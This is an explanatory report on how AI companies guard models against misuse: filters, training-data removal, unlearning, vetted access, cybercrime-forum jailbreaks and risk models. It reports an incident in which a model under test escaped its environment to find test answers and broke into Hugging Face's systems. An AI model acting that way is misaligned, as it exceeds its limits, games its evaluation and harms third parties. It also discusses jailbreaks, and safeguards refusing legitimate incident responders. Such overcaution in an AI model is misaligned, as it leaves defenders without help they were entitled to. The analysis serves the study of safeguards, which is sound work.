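| Whole exchange checked | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Smaller classifier first, larger one second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, larger classifier second | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is much better established than the improvement in security. Cunningham and colleagues call the last design the most robust they have evaluated, but a single breach is little evidence. If the design were no better than the first, testers would have been expected to find between three and four breaches in the same number of attempts, and would have found one or none by luck about 12 percent of the time. The testers' skills and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts working outside the bounty programme found ways to get answers to all eight questions past the third design, using automated tools and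 considerable effort.

The final design blocked 0.05 percent of queries, about a third less than the 0.073 percent the paper later measured for the first design. The paper also compares the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement but is not a like-for-like comparison. The two intermediate designs blocked fewer queries than the final one.

Even so, all four designs slowed misuse. The one breach of the newest filter took 30 hours to find. Some methods that got past the original filters also made the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

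It is hard to judge how much a filter affects legitimate users from a block rate such as 0.05 percent, because the rate counts every blocked query, including any that should have been blocked. At that rate, the filter blocks 50 queries in every 100,000. If one query in 100,000 came from somebody trying to build a weapon, and the filter caught every one, 49 of every 50 blocked queries would still be innocent. Blocking that many innocent queries may be acceptable to prevent a mass killing, but it would be hard to defend if the filter prevented the theft of $200.

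Blocked queries are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users, because most people never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. The average block rate over all traffic therefore can't show how often a filter blocks people who work with such material. In a hypothetical case where biologists sent 0.5 percent of all queries and received all of the refusals, a filter with an overall block rate of 0.05 percent would block one in ten of their queries. In practice, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

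### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals and filters leave the dangerous ability in the model. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring it by removing documents on the relevant subject from the training data. They usually search for these documents with a list of keywords first, then use a classifier for the doubtful cases.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) from scratch, some on all the data and some with the material on biological threats filtered out. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models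 resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

This is the strongest result for any safeguard in an open-weight model, because it holds even when an opponent has the model's files. But the models were small by current standards. They could also still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes what a model would have remembered but not its ability to read and reason.

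Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar on a much larger scale in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot had good reason not to rely on refusals, because British and American government evaluators had found that the safeguards of its previous model, Kimi K3, allowed it to help develop software attacks. NIST, the American standards agency, published the test.

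*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of those points.

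Hacking ability is probably hard to remove this way because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it can often find the same bug in order to exploit it. Knowledge of pathogens includes more specific facts that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its training. Another likely reason is that Moonshot built the new model on top of Kimi K3, so anything K3 had learned about attacks may have survived.

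The released model scored 65.7 percent on a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the cuts didn't ruin it for legitimate programmers. They may still have lowered its score, but there is no score for the version without cuts to compare it with.

The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new networks the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and it now finds that the gap has broadly held. If Moonshot's cuts delayed the spread of these skills, the delay was too short to show up in that estimate.

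### Erasing what a model has learned

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a trained one. In machine unlearning, they collect one set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and another containing the knowledge to keep. They then adjust the model's parameters to worsen its performance on the first set, while penalising any change on the second.

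This works well on the usual tests. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues applied such a method to a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Its accuracy fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), while its score on general knowledge fell by only about one point.

But a model that fails a multiple-choice test may still have the knowledge. Unlearning often suppresses what the model has learned without removing it, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training to avoid this weakness. Suppression may be enough for a closed model, whose files only the company holds, but for an open-weight model, unlearning is more like a refusal that is somewhat harder to undo.

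### Can a model tell what a request is for?

All of these measurements concern whether the safeguard stops the content it should stop. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers who later promoted resilience, argued in March 2024 that nobody can define that content for most misuse. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

Their central example is the phishing email, which can read exactly like an honest one. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the scammer has no reason to show the model. So the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Better refusal training doesn't help, because the conversation doesn't include that page.

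They apply the same reasoning to disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of real news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask ordinary laboratory questions, so guaranteeing that a model never helped would mean making it refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

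The fraud study supports part of this. The models gave more help with the same questions when the stated purpose changed, so they were relying on a clue that a user can remove by lying. But most of the answers gave little help even with the innocent pretext. Models also often have some of the context, though never all of it. A string of 12 questions can suggest a purpose that no single question reveals, as it did in the run where a model refused because of how the conversation was developing.

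Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and want models to refuse those requests. Their original example was sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model doesn't know whether the person in the picture agreed. They accepted the correction and no longer count that case under the exception, but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails.

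That concession means a blanket refusal can be reasonable even when the model lacks the context, as with nudes, because it hinders honest users little and prevents serious harm. So whether to refuse when in doubt depends on how much refusing would hinder honest users. By that standard, the exception also covers detailed instructions for chemical weapons, which hardly any honest user needs. Anthropic's filter suggests that a company can block many such instructions without refusing bioengineering in general. The exception doesn't cover phishing, where innocent requests vastly outnumber malicious ones.

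*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar position. It accepts many of the points in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but objects to ruling out any one place for safeguards, since some belong in the model and others in the surrounding service. Narayanan and Kapoor's own position was somewhat less absolute than their title, as they wrote that aligning models was not useless.

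Citing a framework they had developed with others, they described the extra risk from open models in cybersecurity as low, at least for finding software flaws automatically. That was reasonable at the time, but it is out of date now that an open-weight model exploits four out of five flaws in its developer's test. This gives developers more reason to limit such abilities inside the model, even though Moonshot's attempt achieved little.

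### What an account's history adds

A scammer can avoid mentioning the fake web page in a conversation, but it is harder to make months of activity look innocent. Providers of closed models therefore monitor accounts as well as single requests. Software flags suspicious conversations or patterns, such as the same story told under dozens of names. An analyst then reviews the account's history and decides whether to warn the user, limit the account, close it or inform the police.

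Narayanan and Kapoor consider reviewing an account's activity for misuse far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine and has time to think. If a disinformation campaign has already appeared on social media, the analyst can also compare the posts with what the account produced. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted might also deter some people from trying. Their argument therefore counts against asking a model to decide everything from one conversation, but it is compatible with other technical safeguards that a company can run.

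Review by an analyst is also useful because misuse is rare. If 49 out of 50 blocked queries are innocent, a company that closed an account after every block would mostly punish honest customers. It can instead refuse one answer on weak evidence and wait for more evidence before it bans anyone.

Monitoring usually detects misuse only after it has happened. The first victims may have lost their money by the time the pattern becomes clear, and a banned user may simply open another account. Providers also can't monitor an open-weight model running on somebody's own computer.

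How well it works is largely unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that developers were too secretive for anyone to tell. The one small exception they named was a post about Microsoft's and OpenAI's action against hacking groups. Companies have described many more cases since then, but a list of banned accounts doesn't show how many abusive accounts the company missed or how many of the banned users were innocent. Anthropic published the equivalent figures for its filter.

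### Vetted access for professionals

A company can also get the missing context by asking for it in advance. Under vetted access, a customer proves who they are and why they need the capability, and the company lets them use a model with fewer restrictions. A virologist might show proof of a university post, and a security analyst might show proof of employment and a contract. In 2026, OpenAI built GPT-5.4-Cyber for this kind of customer. It is a version of the company's general model that is trained for defensive security work and refuses fewer requests.

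Once vetted professionals have their own route, the company can set a stricter threshold for the general public without stopping legitimate research. This works best when the people with a good reason are few and easy to identify, as they are for dangerous pathogens. It would help little with phishing. The fraud trainer could apply for access, but so many other people write persuasive emails at work that the company couldn't make the public model much stricter.

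The checks can also fail when an approved employee misuses the access or a thief steals the login. Large firms and famous universities can prove their credentials more easily than a small charity or an independent researcher in a country where the company has no office. A company could measure wrong approvals and wrong rejections by recording how many approved customers it later had to remove and how many rejected applicants turned out to have a legitimate need, but outsiders have little information on either.

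### When safeguards blocked the defenders

A wrong refusal caused problems for Hugging Face in July 2026, after autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems over a weekend, stolen credentials and moved between groups of servers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that the agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and the model had broken out of the test environment to look for the test answers.

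Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions and wanted to use AI to work out what an intruder had done. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

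A log of an attack consists of the attacker's commands, so the requests contained the kind of text that a filter for cyberattacks should catch. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted both this error and its opposite, because a safeguard that lacks the context will refuse innocent people and also miss misuse.

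The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With it, the team reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure doesn't include how long the refusals delayed the team. The delay may have been short, but a hospital or a small company without the hardware and staff to run a large model could not have made the same switch.

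None of these refusals hindered the attack, because the attacking model had no safeguards switched on. Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. But a single incident can't show how often defenders meet refusals or how many real attacks the same filters stop. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

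Vetted access might have prevented the problem if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand, rather than having to apply during the intrusion. The company advised having a capable model tested and ready on one's own hardware before an incident. Running a model on its own hardware also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving Hugging Face's systems, which no arrangement with an outside provider could have done. But the advice depends on someone publishing powerful models that don't refuse to analyse attack code, and attackers can download those models too.

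## Do blocked users of AI give up or change tools?

When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's security team, the team switched to an open-weight one. Criminals can do the same, but they seldom write publicly about it, and an AI company usually can't see what people do after they leave its service. Researchers therefore rely on what criminals write to one another, what AI companies see before they close an account, and what investigators find after an attack. Evidence up to the summer of 2026 suggests that safeguards held back many beginners, who mostly found the alternatives disappointing, but that a government-linked operation went ahead after a refusal. Since September, British officials have reported more attacks by people using cheap open models, so the alternatives may have improved.

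### Reading the cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most detailed study of how ordinary cybercriminals use AI. It uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. The forums are open to anyone and cover hacking, stolen accounts, video-game cheating, romance scams and schemes for making easy money online.

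The researchers first searched for discussion threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "machine learning". They found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. Most were older than ChatGPT, and removing those that began before November 2022 left 97,895.

Two of them then read about 3,200 threads closely (the paper gives both 3,202 and 3,203). They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a computer program had identified. An AI model running on their own machines chose the other 2,603, mainly because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and an AI model writes it. About four-fifths of the model's choices were relevant. But alone they would have given a misleading picture, because the model found what the researchers had told it to look for and missed more common uses of AI in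 the random samples.

The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which added about 77,000 threads. They read 575 of these, or less than 1 percent, compared with about 3 percent of the earlier threads. Their findings for 2026 are therefore less certain than those for earlier years.

### Short-lived bypasses and poor substitutes

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, forum members were sharing jailbreaks, wordings or tricks that get around a model's safeguards. By late 2024, many complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. But many said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards than its American rivals.

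People on the forums were still looking for jailbreaks in 2026, but the methods had become more elaborate. One method from that spring required a reverse-engineering program and models from two different companies. A beginner is much less likely to manage that than to paste in a prompt someone else wrote. Experienced scammers may adapt more easily, since one member described jailbreaking as the same kind of manipulation they already practise on people.

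Members who gave up on the commercial models could download an open-weight one. An old jailbreak keeps working on such a model because the developer can't update a copy on someone else's computer. But Hughes and colleagues found that these models were generally slower and far worse than the commercial ones, and needed powerful hardware.

Other members looked for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as made for crime. WormGPT is the best known. The forums were full of requests for free access and speculation about what such tools might do. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with them. People who appeared to be the developers of one heavily publicised service closed it and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small open model anyone could download. A 2023 study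 by Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 criminal AI services and found that they relied on only eight underlying services.

Beginners could also use ready-made attack scripts, which predate chatbots and are plentiful on the forums, some for sale and some free. They found these more useful than chatbot code that they couldn't correct. When a chatbot refused to help, many of them kept using the tools they already had.

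### Who never met a refusal

Safeguards rarely affected skilled members, because they had little reason to ask for anything suspicious. They used chatbots to find programming errors and look up commands, as they had previously used search engines. From January 2026, many adopted Claude for general coding, as legitimate programmers were also doing.

The people who used AI most were running small money-making schemes. They filled websites with generated articles to collect advertising revenue, wrote e-books on fashionable subjects, or used chatbots to run romance scams on more victims at once. Few of their requests to AI look criminal on their own. Many schemes earned little, partly because many people were trying the same thing. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to AI companions.

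Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have "some clear positive effects" even when people can get around them fairly easily. Each bypass takes time and soon stops working, so it is hard to build a large operation on one. They compare this to police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee. New services keep replacing those the police close, but the closures still make the business more expensive and limit its growth.

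The forum posts are good evidence that bypassing safeguards was a nuisance, but weaker evidence that the nuisance prevented crime. Beginners got little from chatbots without safeguards, so they might not have got much from an unguarded ChatGPT either. But those chatbots ran on weaker models, so the comparison is unfair. Ready-made scripts and the social side of hacking would also explain why beginners used AI so little. New members wanted to learn from other people and belong to a group, and several resented being answered by a machine.

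### What a black-market price can measure

In spring 2023 a forum member offered to turn a photograph of any girl into a nude for $1, with bulk discounts such as 90 pictures for $75. Hughes and colleagues take the apparent popularity of such services as a sign that safeguards were at least partly working, since few people would pay a stranger for images that a mainstream generator would make for free. They contrast this with early 2026, when people used Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without any special skill.

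They suggest researchers could track these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. The price should rise if safeguards improve, because sellers would need more skill and effort to get round them, and it should collapse if a popular free tool starts making the pictures. Economists studying drug enforcement use street prices in a similar way.

Prices also change for other reasons. Cheaper computing or more competition among sellers would push them down even if safeguards were improving, and a surge in demand would push them up. An advertisement gives only the asking price, and the seller may be a fraud. Forum members noticed many more scams after January 2026, mostly fake offers of access to Claude. A useful index would track many sellers of the same product and compare their prices with the price of something that needs similar computing but that no safeguard blocks, such as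 AI-generated logos.

The Grok episode would be a good test of the index. The price of fake nudes should have fallen when Grok began making them, and risen again if X's later restrictions worked, while the price of logos stayed roughly level. Hughes and colleagues proposed the index but didn't build a price series.

Even a well-constructed index would not show how much harm safeguards prevent. A price of $1 suggests they had some effect, but a teenager could easily afford it. Having to find a criminal forum and pay somebody on it probably put most teenagers off.

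### What the forums leave out

Open forums are a poor place to look for states and organised groups. They don't include invitation-only communities or people who communicate only in private, and some discussion has probably moved to Telegram and Discord. Successful criminals also have good reason to keep quiet. In a thread about earning money from AI-generated models, one member said the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to their work.

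Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods tend to leak. If AI had transformed hacking, they would expect people on the forums to be selling tools and tutorials, as happened with earlier innovations. That is a reasonable expectation for crimes in which people sell services to one another, but not for intelligence services, which have no reason to sell their methods on the forums. The forums also contain little about corporate fraud using deepfakes, which the researchers think is mostly committed by more professional groups.

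Posts are also an incomplete record of what people did. A member who complains about a refusal may later find a way around it and never mention it. The researchers didn't have the members' chatbot conversations, so they couldn't see what anyone tried after a refusal.

### A refused user who went ahead

AI companies have records of their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of one case, involving a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. One of the plan's six parts was to use fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints that appeared to come from foreign residents.

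ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, with five of the six themes remaining and only Inner Mongolia dropped. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and cartoons on several websites, none of which appeared to come from the company's models.

The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the case doesn't show that the user switched to another model. The user described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers. The staff may have finished the plan with another model or by themselves. Either way, the organisation had alternatives before ChatGPT refused.

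Few people saw the campaign. By late November none of the YouTube videos that investigators found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The refusal probably did little to keep the audience small, since the user reported that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

Another case in the same report suggests that influence campaigns depend more on their social media accounts than on who writes the posts. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and investigators found six of them online. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. An operation like this would lose little by changing chatbots as long as it kept its large accounts.

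The user's return to the same account was the only reason OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead. Closing the account after the first refusal would have denied the user free help with editing, but OpenAI would probably never have seen the progress report. Companies face this trade-off whenever they decide how quickly to ban someone.

### What happens after a ban

A company usually can't see what users do after it bans them. In one case, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to a romance scam, probably in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men and was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and do their bookkeeping. They also had social media advertising, Telegram channels and a workforce, which OpenAI did not control. OpenAI's report on the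 case ends with the ban, so it doesn't show whether the scam was briefly interrupted or shut down.

Some banned users come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a probably Russian influence operation returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other models that generate video. OpenAI also reported that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use several models at once. If they lose one account, they may rely more on the tools they already have.

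These cases show what some blocked users do, but not how common each response is. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it learned much more about people who returned than about those who disappeared. The wider evidence on cyberattacks has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks had grown, but they attributed this evidence to security analyses by AI companies.

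### The rise in attacks since September

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes incidents across several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to attackers getting inside a system. The attackers used programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. Security specialists had designed these programs to test their clients' defences.

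The NCSC said that attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a program send requests to a model. The two routes get around different safeguards. Someone running an open model has no provider to ban them and can remove the model's trained refusals. Someone who buys resold access to a commercial model still faces its refusals and filters, but can avoid identity checks and replace an account after a ban.

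The forums also had an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and services for evading bans. A growing number of these offers are fake, so a ban can still cost a small-time criminal some money, but it would hardly affect an organised group with a reliable supplier.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Many use older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards he called "easy to overcome". He said that if the model refuses, an attacker can simply start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, someone gave the AI a target and asked it to work out how to break in. After 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness in how a website passed requests to its database.

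The NCSC was more worried about the speed and cost of attacks than about new kinds of attack. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found attackers exploiting only known weaknesses. The AI programs they use search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run, but they also generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The program it encountered most often was Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

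### How firm is the evidence for the rise?

Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a figure for the increase. The NCSC relied partly on reports from affected organisations, which may have become more alert to AI after a year of warnings. Noisy attacks are also easier to notice than careful human ones, so some of the rise could reflect better detection.

Earlier statements make the timing less clear. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) said that experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws companies were finding. The NCSC then dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

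These statements can all be true. The earlier ones compared attacks with the extraordinary number of newly discovered flaws, while the November warning was about AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses. Investigators may also have needed several weeks to recognise a pattern in separate incidents. The rise is probably real, but September is only an approximate starting date, unlike the month when the new OxyContin pill replaced the old one, which economists could treat as precise.

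### Different people and different months

The forum study and the NCSC's warning conflict less than they appear to. Hughes and colleagues studied people who talk on open forums, many of them beginners, and their data end in July. The NCSC described attackers whom organisations had noticed since September, and the FBI's warning about Artex suggests that some of them work for states. Both found that AI mainly helps people carry out familiar crimes. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a forum user discovering a new vulnerability with a chatbot, and the NCSC saw no new weaknesses in the attacks it examined.

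They differ more on how much skill an attacker needs. On the forums, beginners complained that AI was useless to anyone who couldn't recognise its mistakes, and hardly anyone discussed using it to run attacks. The attacker in Argentina gave only rudimentary instructions. Programs like Artex may explain part of the difference, because they contain some of the expertise that forum members lacked. An attacker who uses one doesn't need to know which tool to try next.

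Before they looked at the data, Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures. In the milder one, called "vibercrime", AI helps with coding and routine work but leaves the business of cybercrime much as it was. In the other, the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy a package that does the work of a criminal gang. By July they had found mostly vibercrime. The autumn attacks look like a step towards the Stand-Alone Complex, at least for breaking into systems, though somebody still has to turn the access into money.

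Better open models could also explain the change. Anyone looking for a substitute would already have had plenty of choice. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. But forum members had held back because open models were not good enough. The AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If so, open models as capable as the closed ones that forum members rushed to adopt in January would have arrived between May and August, shortly before the rise that the NCSC reported.

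That is suggestive but far from proof, because the attack programs were spreading during the same period and could have caused the rise even with modest models. The stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, too late to have started the rise.

The rise may have a cause other than displacement. An attacker might choose an open model because it is cheap, without having tried a commercial one. Commercial safeguards would then have neither stopped the attacker nor pushed them elsewhere. To call the choice displacement, investigators would need to know that the attacker had previously met a refusal or a ban.

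Safeguards probably slowed opportunistic users as long as the alternatives were poor, but did much less to slow determined ones, as one would expect from the evidence on theft and opioids. The effect on opportunistic users may now be shrinking, though nobody has shown that beginners have joined the autumn attacks.

### Data that would settle the question

No single organisation can follow a blocked user through every possible next step.

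| What the user does next | Evidence that would show it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | Later conversations in the same account | The AI company |
| Opens or buys another account | Matching devices, payments or patterns of use | The AI company |
| Moves to a rival company | The same identifiers at both companies | The companies together |
| Runs an open-weight model | Files and chat logs on seized computers | Police |
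| Returns to an older method | Interviews, and crimes committed without AI | Researchers and police |
| Gives up | No further attempts by any method | Nobody without the other evidence |

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for fraud. It finds that 300 of the users come back under new names, and a rival recognises another 100 among its own users. The other 600 may all have given up or may all be running open models on their own computers. The share who quit could be from zero to 60 percent, and neither company can narrow the range with its own records.

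A company could estimate how being blocked affects users without answering any more dangerous requests than it does now. It could compare what users do in the month after a request scores just below a filter's threshold and is answered with what they do after a very similar request scores just above it and is refused. Reviewers would have to separate malicious users from innocent ones, who may make up most of the people near the threshold. The result would apply only to borderline requests, and the company would still lose track of users who left the service.

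To track banned users across services, companies could give independent researchers coded versions of the payment details and device identifiers from banned accounts. The researchers could look for matches without learning anyone's name. Privacy law might limit this, and wrongly banned customers could reasonably object if companies used the matches to exclude them everywhere. Companies could reduce that risk by agreeing to use the data only for research.

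Police and incident investigators would have to supply the evidence on open models. They could record which model an attacker used, how the attacker got it and whether a commercial service had refused or banned them first. They could also ask convicted offenders about this, as researchers asked patients what they had taken in place of OxyContin. The police catch only some offenders, and those they catch may lie, but investigators could check their answers against chat logs on seized computers. Separate monthly NCSC counts of attacks using open models, attacks using resold access and attacks without AI would show whether AI-assisted attacks were adding to the total or replacing older kinds.

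The easiest of these studies to start would be to repeat the forum reading on posts from after July 2026, since the archive and the method already exist. If beginners now ask how to install Artex instead of asking for jailbreaks, commercial safeguards are no longer holding them back.

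## How can safeguards and root-cause measures be compared?

An AI company can count the requests its filter blocks, and the police can count the scam compounds they close, but the two counts have no common unit. Choosing between a safeguard and a measure against root causes requires estimating how much harm each would prevent in a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could make this estimate for its safeguards. The paper's formula could also account for root causes, although the paper holds that part fixed.

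The paper describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company wants to make a safety case, a structured argument that the assistant with its safeguards adds less than some agreed amount of risk. To do so, it needs what the paper calls an uplift model, which converts test results into expected damage per year. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs several of its authors, calls this the "critical link" between how a safeguard performs in tests and real-world risk.

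### Attempts, damage and time

The expected damage per year is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on how long people keep trying, and some give up much sooner than others, so the formula averages over them:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
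| *R* | Risk, the expected damage per year | The formula |
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | How the time people will invest varies from person to person | Experts on the threat |
| *p*(*t*) | Chance of success for someone who invests time *t* | Experts, and tests of what the AI can do |
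| *Q* | Dangerous requests a novice makes per week to an unguarded assistant | Tests of what the AI can do |
| *E*(*r*) | Total extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | People paid to defeat the safeguards |

The company calculates *R* three times, and only the success curve *p* changes. Call the curve *p₀* without the assistant, *p₁* with an unguarded assistant and *p₂* with a guarded one. The uplift, meaning the risk that the guarded assistant adds, is then

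*U* = *R₂* − *R₀*

The paper's formula for *R₀* mistakenly uses *p₁*, the curve for the unguarded assistant, instead of *p₀*. As printed, the formula would make any safeguard that slows people down appear to reduce the risk below its level without AI.

To get *p₂*, Clymer and colleagues shift the unguarded curve by the time that people lose to the safeguards:

*p₂*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p₁*(*r*/*Q*)

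Suppose someone sends an unguarded assistant 10 dangerous requests a week, or 80 in 8 weeks. If getting those 80 requests past safeguards takes 6 more weeks, the same person needs 14 weeks to reach the same chance of success.

Safeguards therefore work by raising the time needed. Resilience can instead lower other terms in the formula, either *D*, as a hospital's backup generators do, or the chance of success with or without AI, as when a software company repairs flaws before attackers find them. Clymer and colleagues take the number of attempts and people's willingness to persist as given. A root-cause measure would change those two terms, by leaving fewer people with a reason to try or by giving those who do try a reason to stop sooner.

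### How a company measures the delay

The company estimates *E*(*r*) with a red team, a group it pays to attack its own safeguards. Experts write a set of dangerous requests, and the company records how many each member has gotten answered after each hour of work. Bans would keep interrupting the test, so the company only tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. The testers should be better at getting around safeguards than the novices they stand in for, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

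The delay can disappear quickly if one skilled person finds and publishes a trick that works on every request, because *E*(*r*) then drops close to zero for everyone. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this with made-up inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the company's limit because each attempt takes a long time. A company that repaired or withdrew its assistant within a month would have acted in time. A month is far too slow for a harm that takes an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests are enough, so it does not cover most phishing.

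### What the uplift model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues assume the same number of attempts per year, *a*, with or without the AI. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but say that a company can make all of them cautious, for instance by guessing high. A high guess for *a* helps less than it seems to, because it raises the estimates both with and without AI, and the uplift is the difference between them. An AI that makes an attack easier could also increase the number of attempts, as Felson and Clarke's account of opportunity implies.

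*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models how AI changes the expected losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. It calculates the losses from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. In these models, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses for seven of the nine kinds, most of all for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increase across the different kinds of attack.

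Those results are rough. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other kinds, the team used an AI model playing five imaginary experts. The model's estimates of the added risk from ransomware had been far lower than the human experts', in some cases by a factor of more than ten. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. But their work gives a company reason to check whether its AI attracts new offenders rather than assume it doesn't.

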